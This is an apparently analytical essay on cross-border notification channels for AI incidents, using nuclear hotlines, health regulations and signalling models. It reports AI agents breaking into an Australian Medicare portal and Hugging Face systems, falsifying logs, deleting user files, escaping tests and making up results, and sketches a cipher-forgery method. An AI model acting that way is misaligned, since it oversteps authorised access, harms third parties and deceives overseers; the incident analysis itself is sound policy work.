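A list saves time because it removes most of the judgement, but permission may still be needed. Under the UK government's published protocol for diseases on the always-notify list, its contact point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before notifying the WHO. It has 24 hours from confirmation to notify. If the case looks clear but laboratory results are missing, it may discuss the case with the WHO while it waits.

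In comments to VOA, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested an obvious first entry for an AI list: an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would cover the hospital case, but also a great many smaller events. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving agents that did things nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If governments formally notified each other of every such case, they could overlook the urgent ones. A list also can't include a kind of accident that nobody has thought of, and AI developers have been surprised several times this year. The sensible arrangement is probably the one in the health regulations, with a short list for the clearest cases and the test for everything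 else.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event that has already done harm and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly do so. The OECD's public monitor applies these labels, though an AI system writes the explanations and they are not the OECD's official views. When users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, the monitor classed this as an incident (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). When OpenAI disbanded its team for catastrophic risks, the monitor classed the decision as a hazard (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026).

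Neither label would make a good trigger for an incident channel. B wants a warning when the agent has entered the hospital network but has not yet disabled anything, which is only a hazard in OECD terms. But a foreign company's reorganisation of a department can also count as a hazard, and no government wants an urgent call about that. The labels are better suited to databases, where researchers have time to sort through entries. The channel needs a trigger between the two, namely a specific event under way that may cause serious harm in another country.

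### Why a state keeps quiet

However good the trigger, A's officials have to decide whether to obey it, and they may prefer not to. Let *p* be the probability that harm follows if A stays silent, *H* the amount of that harm, and *C* the cost of disclosure. To keep things simple, suppose that a notification prevents the harm entirely. Reporting is then worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

But A will use its own figures for *H* and *C*, which can be very different from the world's. In an invented example, an event has a 10 per cent chance of causing $200m of harm, so the expected harm is $20m. If disclosure costs the world $5m, mostly in staff time and needless precautions, the world gains from a report. But disclosure may cost A $50m, because foreign customers abandon its developer and other governments restrict its products. A then does not report the event, since $50m is more than the expected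 harm. Much of the money A would lose goes to competitors elsewhere, so it is not a loss to the world as a whole. With these costs, the world would gain from a report of any such event with more than a 2.5 per cent chance of harm (5 ÷ 200), while A reports only above 25 per cent (50 ÷ 200).

So far A has counted all the harm as its own. If nine-tenths of it would fall in B and A cares only about the rest, *H* shrinks to $20m for A and the expected harm to $2m. A disclosure cost of $5m would then be enough to keep A quiet, and at $50m A would stay quiet even if the harm were certain. A government's own interest is therefore the least reliable guide to disclosure when an incident crosses borders.

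A's calculation changes if the truth may come out anyway. Let *q* be the probability that someone else exposes the event, and suppose that a government caught hiding it pays the $50m plus another $30m in lost trust. Silence then costs A an expected *q* × $80m, plus the $2m of harm that A cares about. A reports if 2 + 80*q* > 50, or *q* > 0.6. At Chernobyl *q* was close to 1, because nobody can hide fallout from foreign detectors, yet the Soviet government kept quiet. Perhaps its officials misjudged the odds, or hoped that a few days' delay would help them. The inequality describes incentives and cannot predict what frightened officials will do. For AI, *q* may be much lower than for radiation, because the best evidence is in logs that the developer owns.

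The encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations* notes that governments may hesitate to report an outbreak if they expect unjustified travel and trade restrictions, which has long worried public health officials. Under Annex 2 of the regulations, a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions strengthens the duty to notify, but it also gives the government more to lose by notifying. No wording of the reporting trigger can remove this problem, and later agreements have to deal with states that punish a neighbour for reporting honestly.

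The same incentives apply inside a state. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier this year, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Public agencies can also report late. Services Australia, which runs the country's health insurance and welfare payments, reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It reported 117 of them (71 per cent) 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

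### How long the law gives a developer

In the nuclear convention's model case, a state hears about an accident and then tells its neighbours. With AI, the developer usually has to notice first that something has gone wrong and tell its home government, which can then tell the foreign one. The foreign contact point still has to reach someone who can decide what to do, and a delay at any step holds up the steps after it.

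Governments have begun to set deadlines for the developer's part.

| Rule | Status | Time allowed after the company learns of the event | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Main duties for these systems still to take effect | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death, 15 days otherwise | National authorities |
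| EU code of practice, for general-purpose models | Safety chapter in use since August 2025, for companies that signed it | The same 2 and 10 days; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the urgent cases |
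| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | In force since November 2025 | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet authority |

The Chinese deadlines apply to companies whose own networks or data suffer a serious incident. They look far stricter than the others, but they were designed for a different problem. If an agent run by a Chinese developer disabled a hospital abroad while the developer's network worked normally, the one-hour or four-hour limit probably would not apply. China's rules would be most useful when China is in B's position, because Beijing would learn quickly that something had hit its hospitals.

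California's law has a different gap. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control over a powerful model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single event. A model that deceives its own developer to evade controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a hospital's systems and only scrambled its appointments might fit none of these. The EU code covers more, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a dormant wiki filled with agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of its categories.

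None of these rules requires the authority that receives a report to warn a government outside its jurisdiction. So the deadlines for companies and governments have to be added together. Suppose State A had New York's deadline for developers and followed the timetable in the health regulations for notifying other states. The developer could take 72 hours to report, and A's officials could take another 48 to assess the report and 24 more to notify State B. B could then hear six days after the developer found out, without anyone having broken a rule.

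These deadlines all start when the company becomes aware of the event, so a developer that doesn't examine what its agents did will have less to report than one that searches diligently. A reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise it favours careless developers.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

The best-documented case of an AI incident passing from a company to a foreign government began in June 2026. An OpenAI agent in an internal test was looking for information on medical spending when it gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except the date of the public announcement, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent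 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Who learned what | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access. Nobody notices. | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, during a review of billions of past agent runs. | 54 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address where members of the public report security flaws. | 83 |
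| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates its impact "low", informs the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline. | 88 |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister hear of it. | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it. | 92 |
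| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public in New York, where it is still the 23rd. | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. | 109 |

The access took place on 18 June in the United States. The notice came 83 days later in either country's time. A figure of 84 days comes from counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the notice.

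OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The news then took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. Even a perfect line between the two governments could have shortened only those last nine days, and only if somebody in Washington had known about the incident. OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency, and no American official appears in the published chain up to 19 September. A reporting deadline in the developer's home country would have affected the 29 days, but only better monitoring could have reduced the 54.

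OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the hearing, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more before it contacted those affected, and had since learned to inform them "even with partial information". Nuclear states adopted the same rule in 1986. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. In the inequality, *q* was therefore low, yet OpenAI did eventually report a breach it could probably have hidden. Its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, so the admission was less damaging than it might have been.

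Kwon's explanation for the choice of address is more useful to anyone designing a channel. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Services Australia's staff similarly rated the impact as low because the data were not sensitive, and its security chief planned to mention the breach to the minister's office at a regular meeting. Both judgements would have made sense for an ordinary website flaw, but this may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government site anywhere. The breach would have met a test like Annex 2 whatever its severity, because it was unusual and had crossed a border.

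The emails also show that the victim's officials were in no hurry to publish. On 18 September, a day after the minister's office heard the news, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would say anything publicly without the other's consent. He may just have wanted time to secure the system. But B can also want silence because a public warning would reveal that it failed to notice an intruder for three months. If both ends of a channel prefer to keep quiet, third countries with the same weakness get no warning.

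OpenAI has since become faster. Kwon told the committee that it now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in an unintended way. When an agent broke into a New South Wales government system about a week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours. By then it had been through a public scandal and an apology, so pressure may have contributed as much to the improvement as the new alarms. Still, the faster alert shows that long delays are technically avoidable.

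### When the victim speaks first

The July break-in at Hugging Face was disclosed differently because the company detected the intruder itself. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement about the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible.

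On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, not knowing that its own agents were to blame. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, OpenAI found the evidence on the 20th, and it took public responsibility on the 21st. So for several days the victim and the police knew about the attack, while the company that had caused it did not know it was responsible. If A's government denies all knowledge at 03:00, B's officials should keep in mind that the denial may be sincere but wrong.

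OpenAI told the public about the July attack within a day of finding out, but took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already gone public and investigators were looking for a culprit, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence and would have been humiliated if it were exposed. But the July attack was also much more serious, and OpenAI had one urgent event to examine, while the Medicare breach turned up in a search through billions of old runs. With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences explains the faster disclosure.

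The July disclosure also came in instalments. OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. If OpenAI had waited for the complete list, its notification would have reached Hugging Face much later. The nuclear convention's practice of sending a first notice and then supplements appears to work for AI incidents too, at least when the developer is willing.

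In September OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure, based on its experience, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but has set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. These are targets for publication, and a company could warn a victim sooner, but outsiders can count on a date only for the cases that matter least. A government channel should set the shortest deadline for a first notice in the worst cases and allow more time for the explanation.

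### A channel without domestic rules

In Australia and in July, governments learned what had happened because a company decided to tell them. Some critics therefore see little point in a line between states. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers pass on messages about the American and Russian governments' own actions, such as moving missiles, so each government already has the information it sends. With AI, the American government mostly relies on developers to volunteer what they know. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that copying the nuclear model for AI is pointless without regulation of the companies. Al-Sayed adds that when states discuss an escaped agent, it becomes an incident between Washington and Beijing, and the company failures that let it escape get less attention than they should.

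Triolo is more hopeful about the channel, but he agrees about the order of the steps. He told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

The best reply is that a promise to another state can lead a government to write domestic rules. Once state A has promised to warn state B, A's ministers risk embarrassment whenever B learns of an incident from a newspaper, so they have a reason to demand prompt reports from developers. The nuclear convention depends on something like this, since a state cannot notify others about a private reactor unless the operator tells the state first. The health regulations go further and list the capacities each state must build at home, from local clinics upwards. Al-Sayed also allows that having to fill in a standard message could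 make governments think about technical and organisational questions, and that wider rules might follow.

So far there is little evidence that an AI channel has had this effect. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome the requirement, but the pressure for it came from a breach and an angry prime minister. The reply also depends on the state having made a real promise. Washington and Beijing have published none, so an American official who hears nothing from a developer has not breached any duty to China. The objection is largely right about the line as it stands.

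A more practical way to address the worry about accountability is to require each notification to name the developer and state when it learned of the event and when it told its home government. Notifications under the nuclear convention are already supposed to identify the facility involved. B could use the two times to see whether the company or the government was slow, and so could a court or a parliamentary committee if the record later became public. A developer would then find it harder to escape blame for its own delay, but A's government might also be less willing to send a notification that could reveal a delay of its own.

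## Sending a message and getting an answer

Once the developer has told State A's government about the escaped agent, A has to tell State B. Someone drafts the notification, and an official with the authority to release it approves the text. A's duty desk then authenticates the message by attaching proof of where it comes from, and sends it. B's desk acknowledges receipt, translates the text and takes it to the decision-maker, who may want to reply.

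During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on a specialist blog. By the time the White House had finished a reply, a second, tougher message had arrived. Today transmission takes seconds, and most delays and failures happen in the offices that send and receive the messages.

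### The line of 1963

Washington and Moscow sent the first test messages over their new direct link on 30 August 1963. The link used teleprinters, machines that print text as it arrives by wire, rather than the red telephone of legend, because a written message gives the recipient more time to think before answering than a telephone call does. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup was a sensible precaution, since a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident.

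Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link, each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated the message, checking any ambiguous phrase against the original if needed. Cipher machines combined each message with random characters on a paper tape, and the receiver needed an identical tape to read it. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. Both used a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods. Governments would also need to exchange keys for an AI channel in advance, because during an incident an AI agent may already be inside the network that would carry them.

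Later upgrades added routes and speed. A 1971 agreement provided for two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat and one through Soviet satellites, which came into service in 1978. Fax machines followed in 1986 and let leaders send maps and charts, according to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America*. Since 2008 the line has carried e-mail. The fax agreement also gave the operators their own text channel, so that one could tell the other a message was coming. Without such a channel, A's duty officer would have to guess whether B's silence meant a dead line, an empty desk or a refusal to answer.

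Operators test the line every hour, Washington on even hours and Moscow on odd ones, with messages that avoid politics. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon once sent the rules of golf, which challenged Soviet translators because the Soviets didn't play it.

These hourly tests showed that text could get from one terminal to the other, but not that it could reach the president, and a fault went unnoticed for almost four years. The Kremlin first used the line in earnest on 5 June 1967, when the Six-Day War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered only then that the line ended in the Pentagon and not, as he had assumed, in the White House. He ordered the two to be connected quickly.

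Even so, the exchange was quick. The Soviet message arrived in Washington at 7:59. President Lyndon Johnson approved his reply at 8:47, and it left at 8:57 and reached the Soviet terminal two minutes later, according to the notes on the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Translation could have taken far longer, but the translators translated at sight and produced the official version afterwards. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows that Johnson had another of that week's messages at 8:34 and its official translation at 9:20. On 8 June the gap was just over two hours, going by the times in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. A rough translation can mislead, but B's cabinet would be better off with one at 05:30, clearly marked as rough, than with a perfect one at 08:15.

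Taking an hour to ask a question and get an answer is still slow for bargaining. Simon and Simon's *The Soviet use of the Moscow–Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017) concludes that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it works less well when ordinary diplomacy cannot match its speed. If A's notice reaches B at 05:00, they have time for one or two exchanges before 08:00, so the first notice should answer the questions B is certain to ask.

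### A desk that never closes

The hotline is for heads of government. Under a 1985 presidential directive, American staff may send a message only with the president's explicit approval. That makes sense for a letter to the Kremlin, but it would delay a warning about a runaway AI agent until the president approved it.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, by contrast, pass on the notifications that treaties require, such as advance notice of missile launches. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on them in September 1987, and they opened the following April in the State Department in Washington and the Defence Ministry in Moscow. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had promoted centres that would help manage crises and discuss each side's nuclear doctrine, but the two governments settled for the narrower job of passing on notifications (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear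 Risk Reduction Centers*).

The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes the routine. Staff work three eight-hour shifts a day, and an officer qualified in Russian is always on duty. Another agency drafts each outgoing notification on a form whose structure and wording the two countries have agreed, then sends it to the centre. Watch officers check the draft against the form and the treaty, other staff review it, and the centre transmits it in English within a set period. The standard wording makes the message easier to translate at the other end, and computers can sometimes translate it unaided. When an urgent message comes in, a watch officer telephones the military and intelligence agencies before preparing a written version.

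Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that these notifications are in effect preauthorised. Negotiators settled long ago what each side would report and in what form, so nobody has to ask a minister for permission each time. This is the feature most worth copying for AI. A and B could agree on a one-page form with fields for the developer's name, the time the agent left its task, the addresses to block, whether the agent is still running, and an engineer's telephone number. Either side could enter "unknown" in any field.

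AI incidents will, with luck, be too rare to give the staff of such a desk regular practice. Between 2017 and 2022 the American centre exchanged nearly 13,000 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but only 26 about cyber matters, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. A desk that handled only cyber notices would have dealt with about four a year. Instead, one desk handles both cyber and arms-control messages, and operators on the Moscow line also make contact every two hours, even when there is no news. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of an AI channel with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly because the department already runs this centre.

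Beijing may find this model harder to adopt. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as not used to routine communication without constant oversight from superiors. A Chinese duty officer who needed approval for every message would lose most of the benefit of an agreed form.

Routine contact proved useful on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces, and the military link to Moscow was down after a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon. The risk reduction centre was in a different building, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used it to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov consider the centres effective against misunderstandings but concede that there is little public evidence of what the centres have prevented.

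The line has also stayed open when relations were very bad. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the daily technical contact had continued after Russia suspended New START that February, although American officials expected notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. Watch officers could therefore still send a warning, even though they had much less to tell each other.

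### The cyber message of October 2016

The two governments extended the centres to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, Barack Obama's administration used this channel to contact Moscow about hacking aimed at state election systems. The columnist David Ignatius, cited by VOA, wrote that the message used a template for crisis communication. In part of the message, the administration stated that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it, an official told NBC News.

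Emptywheel's *Now the Spooks Are Leaking Criticism of Obama's Sole Use* (2016) recounts a senior intelligence official's complaint to NBC that the message was "muddled" and gave no clear warning about consequences. If the official was right, the line worked but the message was poorly drafted. Others in the administration may have wanted to keep the threat vague. A template can ensure that a message includes a date and a list of affected systems, but the sender's government still has to decide what it wants to say.

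In this case the victim wrote to the suspected attacker, as B might do at 02:30, before A knows anything is wrong. B would need a different form, with spaces for what its network defenders have seen and what it wants A to check. B would also have to decide whether to mention the cabinet meeting at 08:00. Giving a deadline would help A's staff hurry, but A's ministers might read it as an ultimatum.

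### A rocket notice at the wrong ministry

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket after notifying the Russian Foreign Ministry, as the usual procedure required. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry, and Russia's early-warning radar crews did not know what they were seeing. President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert and, for several minutes, considered with his commanders whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable equipment for ordering a strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who describe the incident, call it perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far.

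The Norwegians sent their notice in good time and Russia received it, but it did not get from one Russian ministry to another. Gottemoeller and Zhukov assume that the notice would have reached the right people if it had gone through Russia's risk reduction centre. That seems likely, because the centre is inside the Defence Ministry.

An AI notification could easily fail in the same way, by not reaching every office that needs it. B's network defenders need the addresses to block, the hospitals need to know whether the agent can return, and the cabinet needs to know who was responsible. If A writes only to B's technical contact, the cabinet may prepare to retaliate even if the defenders respond correctly. A should name in the message the people who must see it, and ask for confirmation from both the desk that received it and the cabinet's staff. A similar request in 1995 might have exposed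 the gap before the launch.

### More routes for the same message

Other designers have concentrated on keeping the connection working. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2025) describes CATALINK, a project the institute began in 2019 to supplement the two-state lines between nuclear powers with a network that several states would share. It draws on mesh networks, in which connected devices, called nodes, pass data to one another. If a node fails, the data can take another path, and the network could also route a message around a state that refused to pass it on. State C's node could relay a message from State A to State B, but C could not read it if A encrypted it for B alone.

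Adding independent routes can make a channel much more reliable. Suppose that each route has a 10 per cent chance of being down during a crisis and that the failures are independent. The chance that two routes are both down is then 1 per cent, and the chance that three are all down is 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all the routes depend on the same software, and an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it, the chance of losing every route is at least 2 per cent, however many there are. Since AI agents are getting good at finding software flaws, a shared network for AI incidents should use several kinds of equipment and software.

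The Institute for Security and Technology presents CATALINK as a last resort. In April 2025 it announced continued support from the Swiss and German foreign ministries. Its experts were still asking in 2024 whether states should use such a system before, during or after a crisis. Extra routes help only with transmitting a message, so the Norwegian notice would have stalled in the Foreign Ministry even if the network had been perfect.

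### When the incident reaches the channel

An AI incident could damage the channel. An agent loose in A's government networks might accidentally disable the duty desk's computers. Al-Sayed also warns of attacks on military command and communication systems, which may house a defence ministry's end of the line. Flooding B's desk with plausible false notifications would take less skill than breaking a cipher. An agent that can falsify logs, as OpenAI's did in July, might also send a false notice that it had stopped, if it reached the right machine. A telephone call in a familiar colleague's voice no longer proves that a notice is genuine, since software can imitate voices.

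Encryption alone does not prevent forgery. Let *m* be a message written as ones and zeros, and *k* the random string on the tape. The encrypted text is

*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*,

where ⊕ compares the two strings digit by digit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Combining *c* with *k* in the same way recovers *m*. Now suppose that someone controls part of the route and can guess *m*. That person can replace *c* with *c* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *m*′, which equals *m*′ ⊕ *k*. The recipient decodes this as *m*′, a message the sender never wrote. Agreed forms make the guessing easier. An attacker who knows that A's notice contains the word RUNNING at a certain point can turn it into STOPPED, which has the same number of letters, without ever seeing the key.

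Modern systems prevent this with a digital signature, a string of characters computed from the whole message with the sender's secret key. If anyone alters a letter, the recipient's check fails. The same check lets B's desk automatically discard large numbers of forgeries. The signed text must also include a serial number and a time, because otherwise an attacker could resend a genuine all-clear from last year.

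Before any incident, A and B should meet in person to exchange what each needs to check the other's signatures. They should also keep their signing keys on machines with no connection to ordinary government networks and agree how to cancel a stolen key. Each message should require two people to release it, as the 1985 directive required for the hotline. If a message could change B's decision, B should also call back over a separate route, using contact details it already had. Calling back matters most if an agent has taken over A's terminal, because a false message would then carry a genuine signature.

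### From 03:30 to 08:00

Suppose that in the hospital example the developer notices the escape at 03:30 and A's contact point sends the notification at 05:00. The other times in the table are also invented, except for the hour allowed for a question and its answer, which is based on June 1967.

| Time | Step | What can fail | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:30 | The developer notices and calls A's duty desk | Engineers spend hours looking for the cause first | A duty to call at once, and a number that someone answers at night |
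| 04:00 | Drafting | Nobody knows half the answers | A form both governments have agreed, with "unknown" as a valid entry |
| 04:30 | Clearance | The one official who can approve the text is asleep, or lawyers start rewriting it | Authority for two people on the night shift to release a first notice |
| 04:55 | Authentication | The key has expired, or only the day shift can use it | Working keys, which every shift has practised using |
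| 05:00 | Transmission | The main line is down | A second route on separate equipment |
| 05:05 | Acknowledgement | A server confirms receipt, but no person has seen the message | A rule that a person answers within ten minutes, after which A tries the second route |
| 05:20 | Translation | "Contained" becomes "destroyed" | An agreed glossary and a translator on duty |
| 05:40 | Delivery to the cabinet's staff | B's desk saves the message for the morning briefing | A list of people to wake, and permission to wake them |
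| 06:10 | B sends questions | They reach a diplomat who cannot answer them | An engineer at the developer who stays reachable and has permission to speak |
| 07:10 | A's answers arrive | A's lawyers hold them back | Agreement on which technical facts A may share without further approval |

Machine translation could shorten the step at 05:20. The American risk reduction centre was already experimenting with it in 2023, according to Hammer. But B should check that its translation tool doesn't run on the escaped model.

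An acknowledgement is more useful if it also tells A what B has done. On 8 June 1967 Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow about an attack on an American ship, the USS Liberty. According to documents in the Jewish Virtual Library, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had received the message and had immediately passed it on to Egypt's president. If B's desk reported at 05:45 that the cabinet's staff had the notice, A would know it could concentrate on the engineering.

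On this timetable, B's cabinet staff have the notice two hours and twenty minutes before the meeting, and A's answers arrive fifty minutes before it. If A's duty officer had to wait for a minister who came in at 07:00, the notice might not leave until 07:15. After the same forty minutes of work in B, it would reach the cabinet staff at 07:55, too late for them to ask even one question.

A and B have to agree in advance on the form, the keys, the glossary, the second route and the rule for acknowledging messages. A can set its developers' duties and its own clearance rules without B. B can decide whom its desk alerts, so it could fix a fault like Russia's in 1995 without A's help.

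A drill would show whether the arrangements work. The UN directory's test messages go only as far as the contact, much as the hotline's tests before 1967 went only as far as the terminal. A more demanding test would begin with a developer's call at 03:30 on a Sunday and end only when someone on B's cabinet staff had read the message and called back.

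## Why the other side should believe the message

A valid signature proves that State A sent the notification, but not that A is telling the truth. At 05:40, B's cabinet staff read that an agent escaped from its developer and that nobody in A ordered it to interfere with a hospital, but A would send the same message if its own intelligence service had deployed the agent.

OpenAI has had to claim more than once this year that its models' actions were unintended. In its statement on the Medicare breach, quoted by Cyprus Mail, it said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and it described their actions in the Hugging Face attack the same way in its technical report. This is fairly easy to believe of a company with no obvious use for Medicare statistics. A government that has quarrelled with B for years will get less benefit of the doubt, even when it is honest.

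### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver whose response affects them both. The sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and the message is more informative when the two want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, and the receiver learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

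After a real accident, A and B both want to stop the agent and avoid a military strike, so A has good reason to be truthful. After an attack, A wants B to hold off responding while the damage spreads. B doesn't know which situation it is in, so it can't tell how far to trust the message. But it can still use part of it. B can easily block the addresses that A lists, and its engineers will soon see whether the intrusions stop.

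Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can make its words more convincing. Leaders can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real crises do not always follow this logic. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops does both at once, since it costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war, and in his model bluffing is possible.

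These models only partly apply to AI incidents, because they are about what a leader will do next, while A has to convince B of something that has already happened. Spending money on a signal helps only if the same signal would be more expensive or difficult for an attacker to produce. Suppose A's president declares on live television that the hospital attack was an accident. He has tied his hands, since proof of a lie would disgrace him. But a lying president who is sure the proof will never come out can make the same broadcast without fearing disgrace.

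*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Most of what A could offer B falls between the two.

### What the claim is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a message should change B's mind. Let *p* be the probability B gave to a deliberate attack before hearing from A, *a* the chance that an attacker would send this message, and *h* the chance that an honest state would. The probability of an attack after the message is

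*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *h*).

All the inputs here are invented. B's cabinet starts at 30 per cent for a deliberate attack by A and, for simplicity, treats every other possibility as an accident. An honest state always says that it was an accident, and an attacker says so 80 per cent of the time. Then

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 25.5%.

Of 100 such nights, 30 involve attacks, and A falsely claims an accident on 24 of them. The other 70 involve accidents, and A says so every time. B therefore hears the claim 94 times, 24 of them false, so hearing it lowers B's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 30% to about 26%.

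Now suppose A instead supplies evidence that an honest state can produce 90 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent of the time:

0.3 × 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 4.5%.

The result depends heavily on how often an attacker can fake the evidence. If attackers can fake it 30 per cent of the time, the result rises to 12.5 per cent. If they can still fake it only 10 per cent of the time, but honest states succeed only 60 per cent of the time, the result is 6.7 per cent.

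However, asking for evidence can make an honest state look like a probable attacker. If A sends none, the same rule puts the probability that A is an attacker at 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or 79 per cent, even though a tenth of honest states would also send none. B therefore has to allow for how early it is. If only 40 per cent of honest states could find the right logs before 08:00, a lack of evidence should raise B's estimate to just 39 per cent.

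The starting figure of 30 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has recorded 44 cases in which a large developer's agents defied their users, escaped from a test or made up results. Each such case that B knows about makes another accident more plausible. But there is no comparable count of attacks that governments passed off as AI accidents, so B's officials would have to guess the starting figure.

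### Logs that nobody can rewrite unnoticed

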